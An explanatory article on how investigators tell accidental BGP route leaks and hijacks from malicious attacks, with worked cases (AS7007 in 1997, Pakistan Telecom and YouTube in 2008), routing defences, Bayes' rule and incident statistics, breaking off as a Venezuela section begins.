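# Telling misconfiguration from malicious attack in internet routing and outage incidents

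## How networks exchange routes, and how routes go wrong

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange automatic messages about which addresses they can reach. The system relies largely on trust. If a network announces addresses that belong to somebody else, or passes on a route it should have kept to itself, traffic around the world can be misdirected within minutes, and people far away find that they can't reach a bank or a video site. They notice the problem long before they know its cause. An engineer may have left out a filter, a government may have ordered a domestic block that spread abroad, or a thief may have wanted the traffic. The sudden failure of a large online service is hard to explain for the same reason, since it can look much the same from outside whether the company or somebody else caused it.

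Attribution means finding out who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended the effect. Investigators usually start with the routing messages, which public archives record. Interpreting these messages requires knowing how networks choose between routes.

### Announcements, paths and preferences

Each separately run network is an autonomous system (AS), which has a single routing policy and an identifying number. Pakistan Telecom, for instance, is AS17557. Networks hold their addresses in blocks, and a block that a network announces as a unit is called a prefix. Networks announce prefixes to each other in Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) messages. The number after the slash in a prefix indicates its size, and a higher number means a smaller block. A /22 holds 1,024 addresses and a /24 holds 256, so four /24s fit inside a /22.

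An invented internet of five networks can illustrate how networks exchange routes. Harbour, a college, holds the prefix 10.20.0.0/22 and buys its connection from Northnet, a large carrier. Northnet exchanges traffic with another large carrier, Southnet. Village, a small access provider, buys its connection from Southnet. Mill, a factory, buys connections from both carriers so that it stays online if one fails.

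```
      Northnet ------- peers ------- Southnet
      /      \                       /      \
 Harbour      +------- Mill --------+      Village
```

Harbour sends Northnet an announcement for 10.20.0.0/22 with the AS path "Harbour". Northnet adds its own name to the front of the path and passes the announcement to Southnet, which does the same and passes it to Village. Village's router now holds the path "Southnet Northnet Harbour". (Real paths list AS numbers, not names.) The last entry is the origin, the network that presents the addresses as its own. Traffic flows the other way, from Village towards Harbour. If a digger cuts Harbour's line, Northnet sends its neighbours a withdrawal, they delete the route, and the withdrawal spreads outward as the announcement did. The basic protocol checks none of this, and a router records the path its neighbour sent.

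A router often holds several routes that cover the same address, and it always uses the one with the most specific prefix. Many incidents depend on this rule. If Village has one route for 10.20.0.0/22 and another for 10.20.1.0/24, it sends a packet for 10.20.1.7 along the /24 route, however long the path and whoever announced it. So anyone who announces part of Harbour's block will draw the traffic for that part from every network that accepts the announcement.

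When a network has several routes to exactly the same prefix, it applies any business preferences first and then usually picks the shortest path. Mill receives routes to Harbour from Northnet ("Northnet Harbour") and from Southnet ("Southnet Northnet Harbour"), and picks the shorter. If Harbour bought a backup line from Southnet, Mill would see two paths of equal length and might send some of its traffic over the backup. To discourage that, Harbour can repeat its own name when it announces to Southnet, which engineers call prepending. Mill then sees "Southnet Harbour Harbour Harbour" and stays with Northnet. Prepending can't force other networks to avoid the backup line. Southnet itself would probably keep using it, because carriers tend to favour a route from a paying customer over any other.

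### Customers, providers and peers

That favouritism has a financial basis. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* explains that a customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic with each other, typically without payment. Harbour, Mill and Village are customers, and Northnet and Southnet are peers.

These relations determine which routes a network may pass on, and to whom. A network may pass its own routes, and those of its customers, to anyone. It may pass a route learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers. *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* (RFC 9234), a standard by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, sets out the rule for each role. The rule makes commercial sense for Mill. If Mill told Southnet that it could reach Harbour, it would be offering to carry other people's traffic between the two carriers,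 over lines it pays for at both ends.

A path that obeys the rule climbs from customer to provider, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends to a customer. It is called "valley-free" because it never goes down and then up again. Village's path to Harbour is valley-free because the route was announced up from Harbour to Northnet, across to Southnet, and down to Village.

Suppose Harbour is back on its single line and an engineer at Mill forgets a filter. Mill then passes Northnet's route for Harbour up to Southnet as "Mill Northnet Harbour". Southnet already has a shorter path from its peer Northnet, but it takes the longer one because Mill is a customer, and it announces that path to everyone it serves. Village's traffic for Harbour now crosses Mill's office connection, which may slow it down or drop most of it. This happens even though every link in the path exists and Harbour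 is the correct origin.

### Route leaks, misoriginations and forged paths

Mill's error is a route leak. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as the propagation of announcements "beyond their intended scope". The policies of the networks involved set that scope. The document, RFC 7908, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, and it sorts the leaks that engineers had observed into six types.

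| Type | What the leaking network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes a route from one provider to another, unaltered | Telekom Malaysia, 2015: about 179,000 prefixes |
| 2 | Passes a route from one peer to another | Three very large carriers in a row in one path |
| 3 | Passes a provider's route to a peer | Cases found by monitoring BGP worldwide |
| 4 | Passes a peer's route to a provider | Hathway, 2015: 336 Google prefixes |
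| 5 | Strips the path and announces the prefix as its own | China Telecom, 2010; Indosat, 2014 |
| 6 | Lets internal prefixes out, often more-specific ones | AS701 and AS705, 2014: about 22,000 prefixes |

Types 1 to 4 all break the valley-free rule and differ only in which kinds of networks are on either side of the leaking network. Type 5 is a different kind of fault because the path itself is false. If Mill announced 10.20.0.0/22 with "Mill" as the origin, that would be a misorigination, an announcement that names the wrong network as the source of the addresses. *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* (Madory, 2023) separates origin errors from errors in the rest of the path because they need different remedies.

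Mill could also announce the path "Mill Harbour". The origin is correct, but the path is forged because no line runs between the two. In August 2022 an attacker used this method to steal from Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service that ran on Amazon's servers. According to Madory, the attacker first planted false entries in a free registry of routing information, which led a transit provider to believe that a small British hosting centre could carry traffic for Amazon's addresses, and then forged a path ending in an Amazon AS number.

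### What the defences catch

Origin validation is the oldest and by far the most widely used of three technical checks on such faults. Harbour publishes a signed record in a shared system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The record lists the networks that may originate Harbour's prefix and the smallest slice they may announce. Other networks compare incoming announcements with the record and can drop those that conflict. Mill's misorigination would fail this check, and so would a /24 if Harbour's record allowed nothing smaller than the /22. The forged path "Mill Harbour" for the whole block and Mill's leak would both pass, because each shows the correct origin.

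IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that 70.3% of routed prefixes had a valid record by 28 September 2026, up from 54.0% a year before. China accounted for almost 60% of the rise, counted by addresses. IPinfo also measured how far announcements travel, using RouteViews and RIPE RIS, public archives of the routes visible from many networks' routers. A typical valid prefix was visible from 596 of those routers, one without any record from 595, and one that failed the check from two. Some failing routes may be local ones that would never have spread far, but filtering surely explains most of so wide a gap. A crude misorigination of a protected prefix now tends to reach few networks.

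RFC 9234 describes a way to prevent and detect leaks. Two neighbours first agree which of them is the customer, or that they are peers. When a router then sends a route to a customer or a peer, it attaches a mark called "Only to Customer" (OTC). In the invented network, Northnet would mark the route for Harbour before giving it to Mill. If Mill leaked the route, Southnet would see the mark on a route from a customer, which can only mean a leak, and discard it. This works even if Mill's equipment doesn't support the scheme, provided that Mill leaves the mark in place. Azimov and colleagues concede that a network can deliberately strip the mark and then leak the route, so the scheme mainly guards against accidental leaks.

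Few networks use the mark so far. In August 2026 Cloudflare reported that only 67 of its thousands of peers had set it over the previous three months. Cloudflare also announced two marked test prefixes globally and found the mark missing from about a third of the paths that came back for IPv4, the older kind of address. Two of the largest carriers, Arelion and GTT, had been deleting the mark as a precaution after earlier software failures. Arelion soon began to preserve it, but GTT had not.

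The newest check, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), is still an IETF draft. It checks the customer-provider links along the whole path, using a signed list of providers from each network. Harbour's list would hold only Northnet, so if Southnet received the path "Mill Harbour", it would see that Mill was not on the list and could reject the route. To catch Mill's leak, Southnet would also need a record from Northnet. A carrier with no providers can declare this by publishing a list containing only "AS 0". If Northnet did this, the path "Mill Northnet Harbour" would fail because it implies that Northnet is Mill's customer.

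ASPA has gaps even in principle. Zhang and Herdes, in *ASPA*, describe how a provider could deceive its own customer. Southnet could falsely tell Village that it had a direct link to Harbour, and Village could not disprove it because ASPA records list providers but not peers. A forger can also sometimes insert a genuine provider to make the path look plausible, though APNIC (2026), the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that the longer path attracts less traffic.

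In practice, the larger gap is deployment. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted records from 4,136 networks on 16 November. Nine of the 15 networks most often listed as providers in those records had published none of their own. A record also has no effect until someone checks it, and in July APNIC described the level of checking on the public internet as low.

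According to the IETF's *ASPA-based AS_PATH Verification* (2026), origin validation filters accidental misoriginations, RFC 9234 deals with accidental leaks, and ASPA covers leaks and offers some protection against forgery. None of these tools tests for motive. A router that rejects Mill's announcement does so because the announcement conflicts with a signed record or an agreed role, whether Mill made a mistake or planned a theft.

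### Why "hijack" and "leak" do not settle intent

In everyday usage, "hijack" often suggests malice, as Madory observes, and people tend to assume that a "leak" was an accident. Experts disagree about where one ends and the other begins, and some define the words by mechanism alone. Qrator Labs' *BGP Route leaks vs BGP Hijacks* classifies Types 1 to 4 as leaks and Types 5 and 6 as hijacks, while Sriram and colleagues call all six leaks. China Telecom's misoriginations of April 2010 are therefore a hijack under Qrator's scheme and a leak under Sriram's, even if the facts of the case are undisputed.

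Where the traffic ends up doesn't separate leaks from hijacks either. Qrator Labs holds that leaked traffic almost always reaches its destination, whereas hijacked traffic goes to a third party and stays there. But in three of the four Type 5 examples that Sriram and colleagues give, including China Telecom's, the data still reached its proper destination through the wrong network.

It is clearer to use "hijack" for any announcement of a prefix without its holder's consent, even an accidental one, and "malicious hijack" for an attack. A leak may also be deliberate. For example, Mill's owner could pass Northnet's routes to Southnet to read the traffic, then blame a forgotten filter. Madory warns that attackers may try to disguise their attacks as accidents, and Sriram and colleagues, who think most leaks are misconfigurations, accept that some may be malicious.

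"Accident or attack?" is in any case too coarse a question. At least four explanations can lie behind the same announcement:

- A plain mistake. Nobody wanted to divert any traffic.
- A deliberate local act that spread by mistake. Pakistan Telecom meant to cut off YouTube inside Pakistan in 2008, and its false route escaped. According to Madory the same thing happened with blocks on Twitter in Myanmar in 2021 and in Russia in 2022. Here the hijack was intentional and the worldwide effect was not, so a bare finding that somebody acted "deliberately" would mislead.
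- An attack by the operator. BackConnect, a security company, publicly defended a hijack that it admitted carrying out, saying that it had wanted to regain control of a server that was directing attacks. Researchers then found that it had been involved in numerous earlier ones.
- An attack by someone who has taken over the operator's equipment or accounts. The AS number in the path identifies a network and not the person at the keyboard, and the operator may be a victim too.

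### AS7007, a plain mistake

The first big routing failure on the internet shows how much a mistake can look like an attack. On 25 April 1997 MAI Network Services, a small American provider that used the number AS7007, began to announce large parts of the internet as its own. Bono (1997) gave the company's account the next day in *7007 Explanation and Apology*. At 11:30 a.m. a customer had sent MAI's router some 23,000 routes. MAI had no filter on what that customer could send, which Bono acknowledged as the company's error. The router then split the routes into smaller blocks and stripped off their paths, in what he called an "as yet unexplained twist of bits". This produced more than 73,000 announcements, each naming AS7007 as the origin. Routers that accepted them preferred them to the genuine routes because they were more specific.

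MAI cut its link to the carrier Sprint at 11:45, restarted the router at noon, and unplugged everything at 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say it was still seeing the routes. Other networks had stored them and kept passing them on, and providers around the world called MAI until late afternoon.

Freedman (1997), in *7007*, described the incident that same day from the position of an affected outsider. His company, another provider, lost its connection to the outside world at 11:30. Its engineers kept clearing the false routes, but the routes kept returning through three of the largest carriers. Someone in that position had good reason to suspect an attack. The announcements claimed other people's addresses in the form that overrides the real routes, and they persisted after the machine that had sent them was offline. Freedman also noted that the router had wiped the original paths,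 which hid the customer the routes came from, as an attacker covering their tracks might have done.

Bono denied any malice and said he was not sure he could reproduce the event if he tried. An operator's denial is weak evidence alone, since a guilty operator would also deny it, and Freedman's explanation of the cause came from MAI as well. There is stronger evidence that the incident was an accident. The routes hit a large part of the internet at once and singled out no victim, the flood overwhelmed MAI's own equipment, and the company disconnected itself from the network to stop it. Freedman passed on MAI's suspicion of a bug in the router's software, and Madory, writing 26 years later, also attributes the incident to such a bug.

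## Reconstructing a routing incident: Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

In 1997, outsiders had to rely on MAI itself for most of what they knew about the AS7007 incident. By the time YouTube became unreachable from much of the internet for about two hours on Sunday 24 February 2008, anyone could look up which network had announced YouTube's addresses, when, and through whom. Investigators begin with those facts and leave motive until later, because asking why Pakistan attacked YouTube assumes the answers to several questions that they can settle using the routing archives.

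### What to establish first

The questions have a natural order, since each answer narrows the next.

| Question | What route collectors show | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which prefixes? | The exact blocks, and whether they are more specific than the usual ones | A list of the services that ran on those addresses |
| 2. Which origin and path? | The path as routers received it, true or false | Registry records of who holds the prefix |
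| 3. Who passed the route on? | The networks listed in the path | Those networks' filters and settings |
| 4. How far did it spread? | Which of the contributing routers adopted it | Traffic tests from many more networks |
| 5. How long did it last? | The times of the first announcement and the last withdrawal | The victim's traffic graphs |
| 6. What happened to the packets? | Nothing | Traffic tests, and the logs of the network that drew the traffic |

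A route collector connects to the routers of volunteer networks as if it were a neighbour and stores the routes they send. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024) lists the useful contents of a stored route as its arrival time, prefix, AS path, and any communities (labels that networks attach to routes). The University of Oregon's Network Startup Resource Center manages RouteViews and, according to APNIC's *All the new things* (2026), coordinates with RIPE RIS in Europe so that the two archives together capture as much as possible. In May 2023, RIS had 1,526 contributing routers and RouteViews had 1,071, but only about a third of them sent routes for nearly the whole internet.

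These archives provide strong evidence on the first three questions, but a forger can invent the part of a path behind its own AS number. Measuring duration mostly means reading timestamps, although very brief leaks can mislead automatic detectors.

The spread of a route is harder to measure. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three RouteViews collectors, which received routes from just over 370 routers, on an internet of 77,600 networks. The paper also describes a case in which a router's own table is misleading. Suppose that Mill, in the invented network of the previous section, falsely announces 10.20.1.0/24. Village checks origins and discards the route, so its table shows only the genuine path to Harbour. But that path runs through Southnet, which doesn't check origins and has accepted Mill's /24. Southnet forwards Village's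 packets to Mill, and Village can't see this unless it tests the traffic or consults another network's routes.

*Estimating the Impact of BGP Prefix Hijacking* (Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues, 2021) used simulated hijacks to test how well the collectors could estimate the share of networks affected. With 228 contributing networks, the typical error was about 10 percentage points when the hijacker posed as the origin. The same number of networks picked at random would have cut the error to 2.6 points. The contributors are spread unevenly over the internet, so many of them duplicate each other's view.

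The sixth question needs different evidence, because the announcement may be identical whether the hijacker drops the packets, answers them while posing as the victim, or reads them and forwards them to the victim. Investigators can run traceroutes, which list the machines that packets pass through. The victim can also ping machines in other networks. If no reply comes back, the remote network is probably sending its traffic to the hijacker. Sermpezis and colleagues point out that the ping test fails when the hijacker forwards what it intercepts, because the reply still arrives.

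### From 18:47 to 21:01

YouTube announced 208.65.152.0/22 from its own network, AS36561. Its website used three addresses, ending in 153.238, 153.251 and 153.253. All three were in one quarter of that block, 208.65.153.0/24, which YouTube didn't announce separately. Its name servers, which translate "youtube.com" into an address, were in the same quarter, so a single, more specific route could make both the website and the name servers unreachable.

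The main timeline comes from *YouTube Hijacking*, a study by RIPE NCC, which runs RIS. Renesys, a company that monitored routing for paying clients, had its own feeds from 170 networks. *The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) gives the company's counts of how many networks carried the false route.

| Time (UTC) | What changed | Effect in Renesys's data |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) announces 208.65.153.0/24 and PCCW Global (AS3491), a Hong Kong carrier, passes it on | 9 networks carry the false route by 18:48, 93 by 18:49, and 97 by 18:49:30 |
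| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | About 40 networks drop the false route by 20:08:30 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as separate /25s | 25 more networks prefer YouTube by 20:19:37 |
| 20:51 | The false path grows from "3491 17557" to "3491 17557 17557" | Renesys records the longer path |
| About 21:00 | PCCW withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The false route disappears |

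The short path "3491 17557" answers both the second and third questions. Pakistan Telecom presented itself as the origin of YouTube's addresses, which makes this a misorigination, and PCCW passed the route to the rest of the world. The two timelines differ slightly at the end. Renesys puts the withdrawal at 20:59:39, while RIPE NCC received the last false announcement at 21:01:22. A gap of that size is unsurprising because a withdrawal takes time to spread through the network.

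The reach of the hijack is much less certain than its timing. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, a reprint of Renesys's first analysis, estimates that a little more than two-thirds of the internet saw the route. The 97 networks were only 57% of those Renesys watched, but most of them were carriers that serve many others. ABC News' *Pakistan causes YouTube outage for two-thirds of world* instead reported the figure as a share of the world's internet users, which nobody had measured. RIPE NCC warned that its data could not show how many sites had lost their traffic to YouTube.

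### Why the repairs only partly worked

Until 20:07, routers that accepted the false route preferred it because its /24 was more specific than YouTube's /22. YouTube then announced its own /24, which made the two routes equally specific, so routers chose between them by business preference and path length. *Tubular Routing* (Huston, 2008) describes the result as a split by distance, in which networks "close" to YouTube returned to its route and networks close to PCCW stayed with Pakistan Telecom's.

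A difference of one entry in path length could determine which route a network used, as happened at RIPE NCC's own network, AS3333. One of the two false paths it used, "3333 12859 3491 17557", had four entries. The genuine path it later adopted, "3333 3356 3549 36561", was the same length, so AS3333 had no reason to switch based on length. At 20:51 the extra 17557 made the false path one entry longer, and about a minute later AS3333 was using YouTube's route.

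Filters may also have hindered YouTube's response. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, wrote that only YouTube's peers, and none of its providers, seemed to have accepted its /24, and blamed strict filters that kept a customer from announcing smaller pieces of its own block in an emergency. A reply on the NANOG list, where North American network operators discuss faults, attributed the pattern to path length and the preference for customer routes. It is hard to tell from the archives which explanation is right, because a router passes on only the route it has chosen. A router that had rejected YouTube's /24 and one that had kept it as a backup would both have sent the collector the Pakistani route.

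The /25s were a stronger remedy, but they reached fewer networks. A /25 holds 128 addresses, and all three of YouTube's web addresses were in the upper half of the /24. Any router that accepted the /25 covering that half would send the traffic to YouTube, but most providers refused blocks smaller than a /24. *YouTube Hijacking* (Antony, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports that near the end of the incident, 112 of the routers feeding RIS had YouTube's /22 and 105 had its /24, but only 21 had the /25.

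Huston concludes that the /25s were not effective, but Renesys saw them bring back 25 networks that the /24 had not, so they helped slightly. By 20:20 about 65 of the 97 networks had returned to YouTube, and roughly a third were still sending its traffic to Pakistan.

Only PCCW or Pakistan Telecom could fully stop the hijack. About an hour after the withdrawal, Lockhart (2008) wrote in *YouTube IP Hijacking*, a message to NANOG, that several people, including YouTube's staff, had phoned PCCW's operations centre, and that PCCW claimed to be shutting down its links to Pakistan Telecom. Lockhart guessed that PCCW had either closed the main link or filtered the route there, and that the extra 17557 appeared because the announcement kept arriving over a backup line on which Pakistan Telecom was prepending. RIPE NCC's data fit a closed link better than a filter, because the extra number appeared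 on all of Pakistan Telecom's announcements, not just the route for YouTube.

PCCW's last step was drastic, though less so than some accounts suggest. Renesys wrote that PCCW had disconnected Pakistan Telecom, and Senki's *YouTube Black Hole*, an engineer's commentary, criticised PCCW for disconnecting a customer when one more line in a filter would have been enough. According to RIPE NCC, PCCW withdrew every prefix that Pakistan Telecom originated but kept carrying routes for other Pakistani networks that reached it through AS17557, so the country was not cut off.

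The fate of the packets is known only roughly. YouTube's spokesman told Spencer (2008), in *How a System Error in Pakistan Shut YouTube*, that the traffic was going to Pakistan and "subsequently dropping". Renesys thought that Pakistan Telecom had "apparently" set its routers to discard it. *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a Columbia University blog post from the same day, assumed instead that the company had set up its own machines at YouTube's addresses to display a notice about the ban. Traceroutes may not have helped much at the time. *How YouTube was "Hijacked"* (2009), an MIT course note by Hari Balakrishnan, suggests that congestion from the flood of requests stopped the test packets before they reached Pakistan Telecom, and that the first real clue came from the logs of routing announcements.

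### Who was responsible for each step

The domestic block was deliberate. In *PTA's Directive to block Internet Website*, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority announced that, after meeting with several ministries, it had told the country's internet providers to block YouTube over an anti-Islamic film. It also promised to avoid affecting anyone unconnected with the offending material.

The order explains the size of the false route. According to Global Voices (2008), the order covered one video and the three addresses. TransWorld, a rival carrier, could block just the video. Pakistan Telecom's equipment could block only by address, and the /24 was a convenient range that contained all three. Some Pakistanis doubted the official reason. An activist told Spencer that the government had wanted to suppress videos attacking President Musharraf, some of which alleged election fraud, and the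 regulator denied it. This dispute over why Pakistan wanted to block viewers at home doesn't bear much on whether anyone meant to block the rest of the world.

The export of the route looks accidental, and *Internet Routing Insecurity* (McPherson, 2008) describes two ways it could have happened. In one, an engineer manually configures each router to discard packets for YouTube, forgetting that the routers copy all such manual entries into their BGP announcements. Neighbouring networks then receive the discard route as an offer to deliver YouTube's traffic. In the other, an engineer uses BGP to distribute the discard instruction inside the company, and a faulty policy lets it out. Senki assumes the second method and names two missing safeguards, a label telling routers not to pass the route on and an outbound filter to catch it if they did.

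People familiar with Pakistan Telecom's network told Spencer that the instructions were meant only for traffic inside Pakistan and had spread because of errors in handling its routers. This is the closest account to testimony from inside the company, but Spencer didn't name these people, so an outsider can't judge how much they knew.

PCCW failed to check Pakistan Telecom's announcements against a list of the prefixes it could legitimately announce. Renesys counted fewer than 1,000 of these, a manageable number. One NANOG contributor complained that PCCW refused to filter its customers in this way, "as evidenced by this and past leaks". Another listed large carriers that did filter, including AT&T, Sprint and NTT. If the complaint is right, PCCW had lacked these filters since long before the YouTube incident, so their absence is stronger evidence about its standards than about its intentions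 that Sunday. PCCW told BBC News, in *Pakistan lifts the ban on YouTube*, only that it was "reviewing the event".

### What people concluded at the time

Operators began to argue about motive while the false route was still circulating. In NANOG's *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), Will Hargrave objected to the assumption of malice and thought stressed staff at Pakistan Telecom had more likely made a mistake. Hargrave supposed that the /24 led to a machine displaying a notice about the ban and had leaked through PCCW because of bad filters. Neil Fenemor agreed that the wider problem was probably a mistake, blaming poor outbound policies at Pakistan Telecom and poor inbound ones at its provider, though the national block was deliberate. Both had distinguished the block from its worldwide spread within about two hours of the first announcement.

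Tomas Byrnes disagreed. He had hosted a site with the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, which was still being attacked, and he argued that "the Islamic world" no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. His argument generalised from unidentified attackers to a huge population and did not address Pakistan Telecom's routers. Byrnes also wanted networks to reject every route with AS17557 in its path until Pakistan Telecom had fixed its announcements and explained how it would prevent a repeat. This would have penalised the other Pakistani networks that depended on the company.

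The regulator denied both intent and responsibility. "We are not hackers. Why would we do that?" its head, Shahzada Alam Malik, asked in the Southeast Missourian's *Pakistani regulator lifts block on YouTube* (2008). He said that a "malfunction" elsewhere had probably caused the wider problem, allowed that it "could be an accident", and doubted that Pakistan's technical people had done it. The routing archives contradict the suggestion that the fault lay elsewhere, because the false route listed AS17557 as its origin from the start, but they neither support nor contradict the denial of intent. Malik may not have known where the fault lay, since the regulator gave the order and Pakistan Telecom carried it out.

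The strongest evidence for an accident is how closely the route fits the order, which explains the route's existence and size without assuming a foreign target. Such an explanation matters more here than it would have for AS7007, whose flood looked accidental partly because it singled out no victim. Pakistan Telecom's route hit one company that the government had just condemned, which would look like strong evidence of an attack if there had been no order.

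The consequences for Pakistan Telecom also suggest misconfiguration, though less strongly. The block already worked within Pakistan, so exporting the route added nothing to it and drew much of the world's YouTube traffic onto the company's own lines. Brown and Zmijewski (2008) joked in the subtitle of *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube* that the company had managed a denial-of-service attack on itself. An attacker might have accepted the extra traffic or failed to foresee it.

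The duration of the incident fits an accident less well. Pakistan Telecom's route lasted for more than two hours and ended only when PCCW withdrew it, whereas MAI had unplugged its own network within 45 minutes in 1997. It was nearly midnight in Pakistan when the route leaked, so a small night staff could explain the delay, as could congestion or indifference.

An accident is the much more likely explanation, but the routing archives alone could not have established that. If somebody at Pakistan Telecom had wanted YouTube off the air everywhere and had used the government's order as cover, RIS would have stored the same /24 from the same origin at the same minute, because the announcement is the same whether an engineer forgets a filter or removes it. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the router's settings from before and after 18:47, the log of who changed them, and a conversation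 with whoever was on shift.

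## Checking how often the same thing happens by accident

Outsiders seldom see a router's settings or speak to whoever was on shift, so they need other ways to judge whether an anomaly was an accident. They can check how often networks produce the same anomaly by mistake. If mistakes produce a certain kind of strange route every week, another one is weak evidence of an attack.

A base rate is how often a kind of event occurs, or has a given cause, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Bayes' rule is a formula for combining the base rate with that evidence.

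### Bayes' rule with invented figures

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 200 routing anomalies is malicious, and that a certain sign, such as a bank among the affected networks, appears in 60% of malicious anomalies and 3% of accidental ones. An investigator who finds the sign might conclude that the anomaly is probably an attack, because the sign is 20 times as common in attacks as in accidents.

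Counting cases shows the mistake. Of 20,000 anomalies, 100 are malicious and 19,900 are accidental. The sign appears in 60 of the malicious ones and 597 of the accidental ones, which makes 657 anomalies with the sign. Only 60 of those, or about 9%, are malicious. The sign has raised the probability of malice a long way, from 0.5% to 9%, but an accident is still ten times as likely. As a formula:

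```
                           P(sign | malicious) × P(malicious)
P(malicious | sign) = ---------------------------------------------
                       the same  +  P(sign | accident) × P(accident)

                              0.60 × 0.005
                    = ----------------------------- = about 0.09
                       0.60 × 0.005 + 0.03 × 0.995
```

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The same sign would raise the probability of malice to 51% if 1 in 20 anomalies were malicious, but to only 1% if 1 in 2,000 were. A second sign of equal strength would raise the probability from 9% to 67% if it were independent of the first, but signs often aren't independent. Pakistan Telecom's false route in 2008 hit a single famous company and was more specific than the genuine route. Both features came from one order to block YouTube, so an investigator who treated them as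 independent would have counted the same fact twice.

The same arithmetic applies to software that classifies routing anomalies and to guesses about why a large online service has failed. In each case, the base rate is the hardest number to find.

### What operators admitted in 2002

Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson made the first quantitative study of routing mistakes in *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (2002). For 21 days from 26 December 2001, they monitored the routes that a RouteViews collector received from 23 routers. They looked for changes that lasted less than a day, reasoning that operators usually keep deliberate policy changes but soon correct mistakes. These changes were new prefixes, new origins or paths that broke the valley-free rule. The researchers then emailed the operators involved in each incident to ask whether it was a misconfiguration and what caused it.

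| | New prefixes or origins | Paths that broke the valley-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected | 3,748 | 684 |
| Incidents that operators explained | 1,102 (29%) | 245 (36%) |
| Misconfigurations, among those explained | 945 (86%) | 211 (86%) |
| Other causes, among those explained | 157 (14%) | 34 (14%) |

Mistakes were routine, affecting between 200 and 1,200 prefixes every day, up to 1% of all prefixes then in use. Nearly three in four new announcements were errors. Most did no harm, and only 13% of confirmed mistakes involving new prefixes or origins cut anyone off. About half ended within ten minutes.

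In 2002, Mahajan and colleagues estimated that networks accidentally hijacked unrelated networks' addresses roughly 15 times a day. This is their most useful finding for anyone who suspects an attack. The usual cause was a typing error by a network whose own addresses looked similar to the victim's. Operators confirmed 54 such accidents, all of which had disrupted the victim's connectivity.

The 14% of incidents that were not misconfigurations were also mostly harmless. Operators had switched to backup routes after a failure, tested a new configuration, moved to a new provider or tried to balance their traffic. Most of these acts were deliberate, but none of the causes listed in the study was an attack on another network.

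The study is much better evidence that accidents were common than that attacks were rare. Around 70% of the incidents went unexplained, and an attacker has good reasons to ignore a researcher's email or to blame a typing error. Mahajan and colleagues believed that the unexplained incidents had similar causes to the explained ones, because the operators' replies agreed with their own tests. Operators reported lost connectivity in 12% of the incidents involving new routes, and the tests found it in 11%. But that agreement is about the incidents' effects, not the motives behind them. The study also left out anything that lasted longer than a day, and the researchers mention in a footnote that some operators had been known to announce routes to rivals' machines to disrupt them.

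### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Origin validation now stops many of the mistakes that Mahajan and colleagues found in 2002. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against network attacks, publishes regular counts of more recent incidents. Its annual figures come from *2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026), and its early 2026 figures come from *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* and *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026). The third-quarter figures, which the company issued under its Russian name, Curator, appear in ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026).

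| Period | Leaking networks per month | Hijacking networks per month | Global leaks | Global hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,977 | 10,412 | 33 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,966 | 8,587 | 25 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | About the same as a year earlier | 7,619 | 7 | 1 |
| April to June 2026 | 1,996 | 6,047 | 7 | 0 |
| July to September 2026 | 6.4% fewer than a year earlier | 38.2% fewer than a year earlier | 11 | 1 |

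The monthly columns show the number of networks involved, so a network that makes one typing error counts the same as one that hijacks a thousand prefixes. The "global" columns show the number of incidents that pass thresholds for prefixes affected, networks affected, and how far the false routes spread. There were 25 such leaks in the first nine months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025.

Cloudflare Radar, a public website that reports leaks automatically, uses a far lower threshold. It reports a leak if a single message contains a path that breaks the valley-free rule. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026), by Doug Madory, gives the ID numbers and times of several reports. Report 462460 dates from 2 January 2026 and report 497796 from 31 March. If Cloudflare numbers its reports consecutively, it reported about 400 leaks a day over that period, compared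 with the two or three a month counted under the higher threshold.

None of these counts measures the share of incidents that are malicious. Size thresholds may exclude attacks, because a careful attacker has no reason to take more addresses than necessary. Qrator recorded no global hijack in the second quarter of 2026, but BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign that began that June and forged the origins of just 13 small prefixes belonging to Chinese carriers.

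Base rates also go out of date. Qrator attributes the fall in hijacks to the spread of origin validation, and the lack of a similar fall in leaks to the slow adoption of newer defences. A filter that blocks typing errors also blocks crude attacks, but attackers can change their methods to get past it. The hijacks that still get through may therefore include a larger share of attacks than they did in 2002, so the old survey may be a less reliable guide to whether a new hijack is an accident. It is safer to assume that most leaks are accidents, since far less has changed for leaks.

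### Suspicion in Venezuela, January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets around Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two days later, a security newsletter reported an anomaly in Venezuelan internet routes on the afternoon before the attack.

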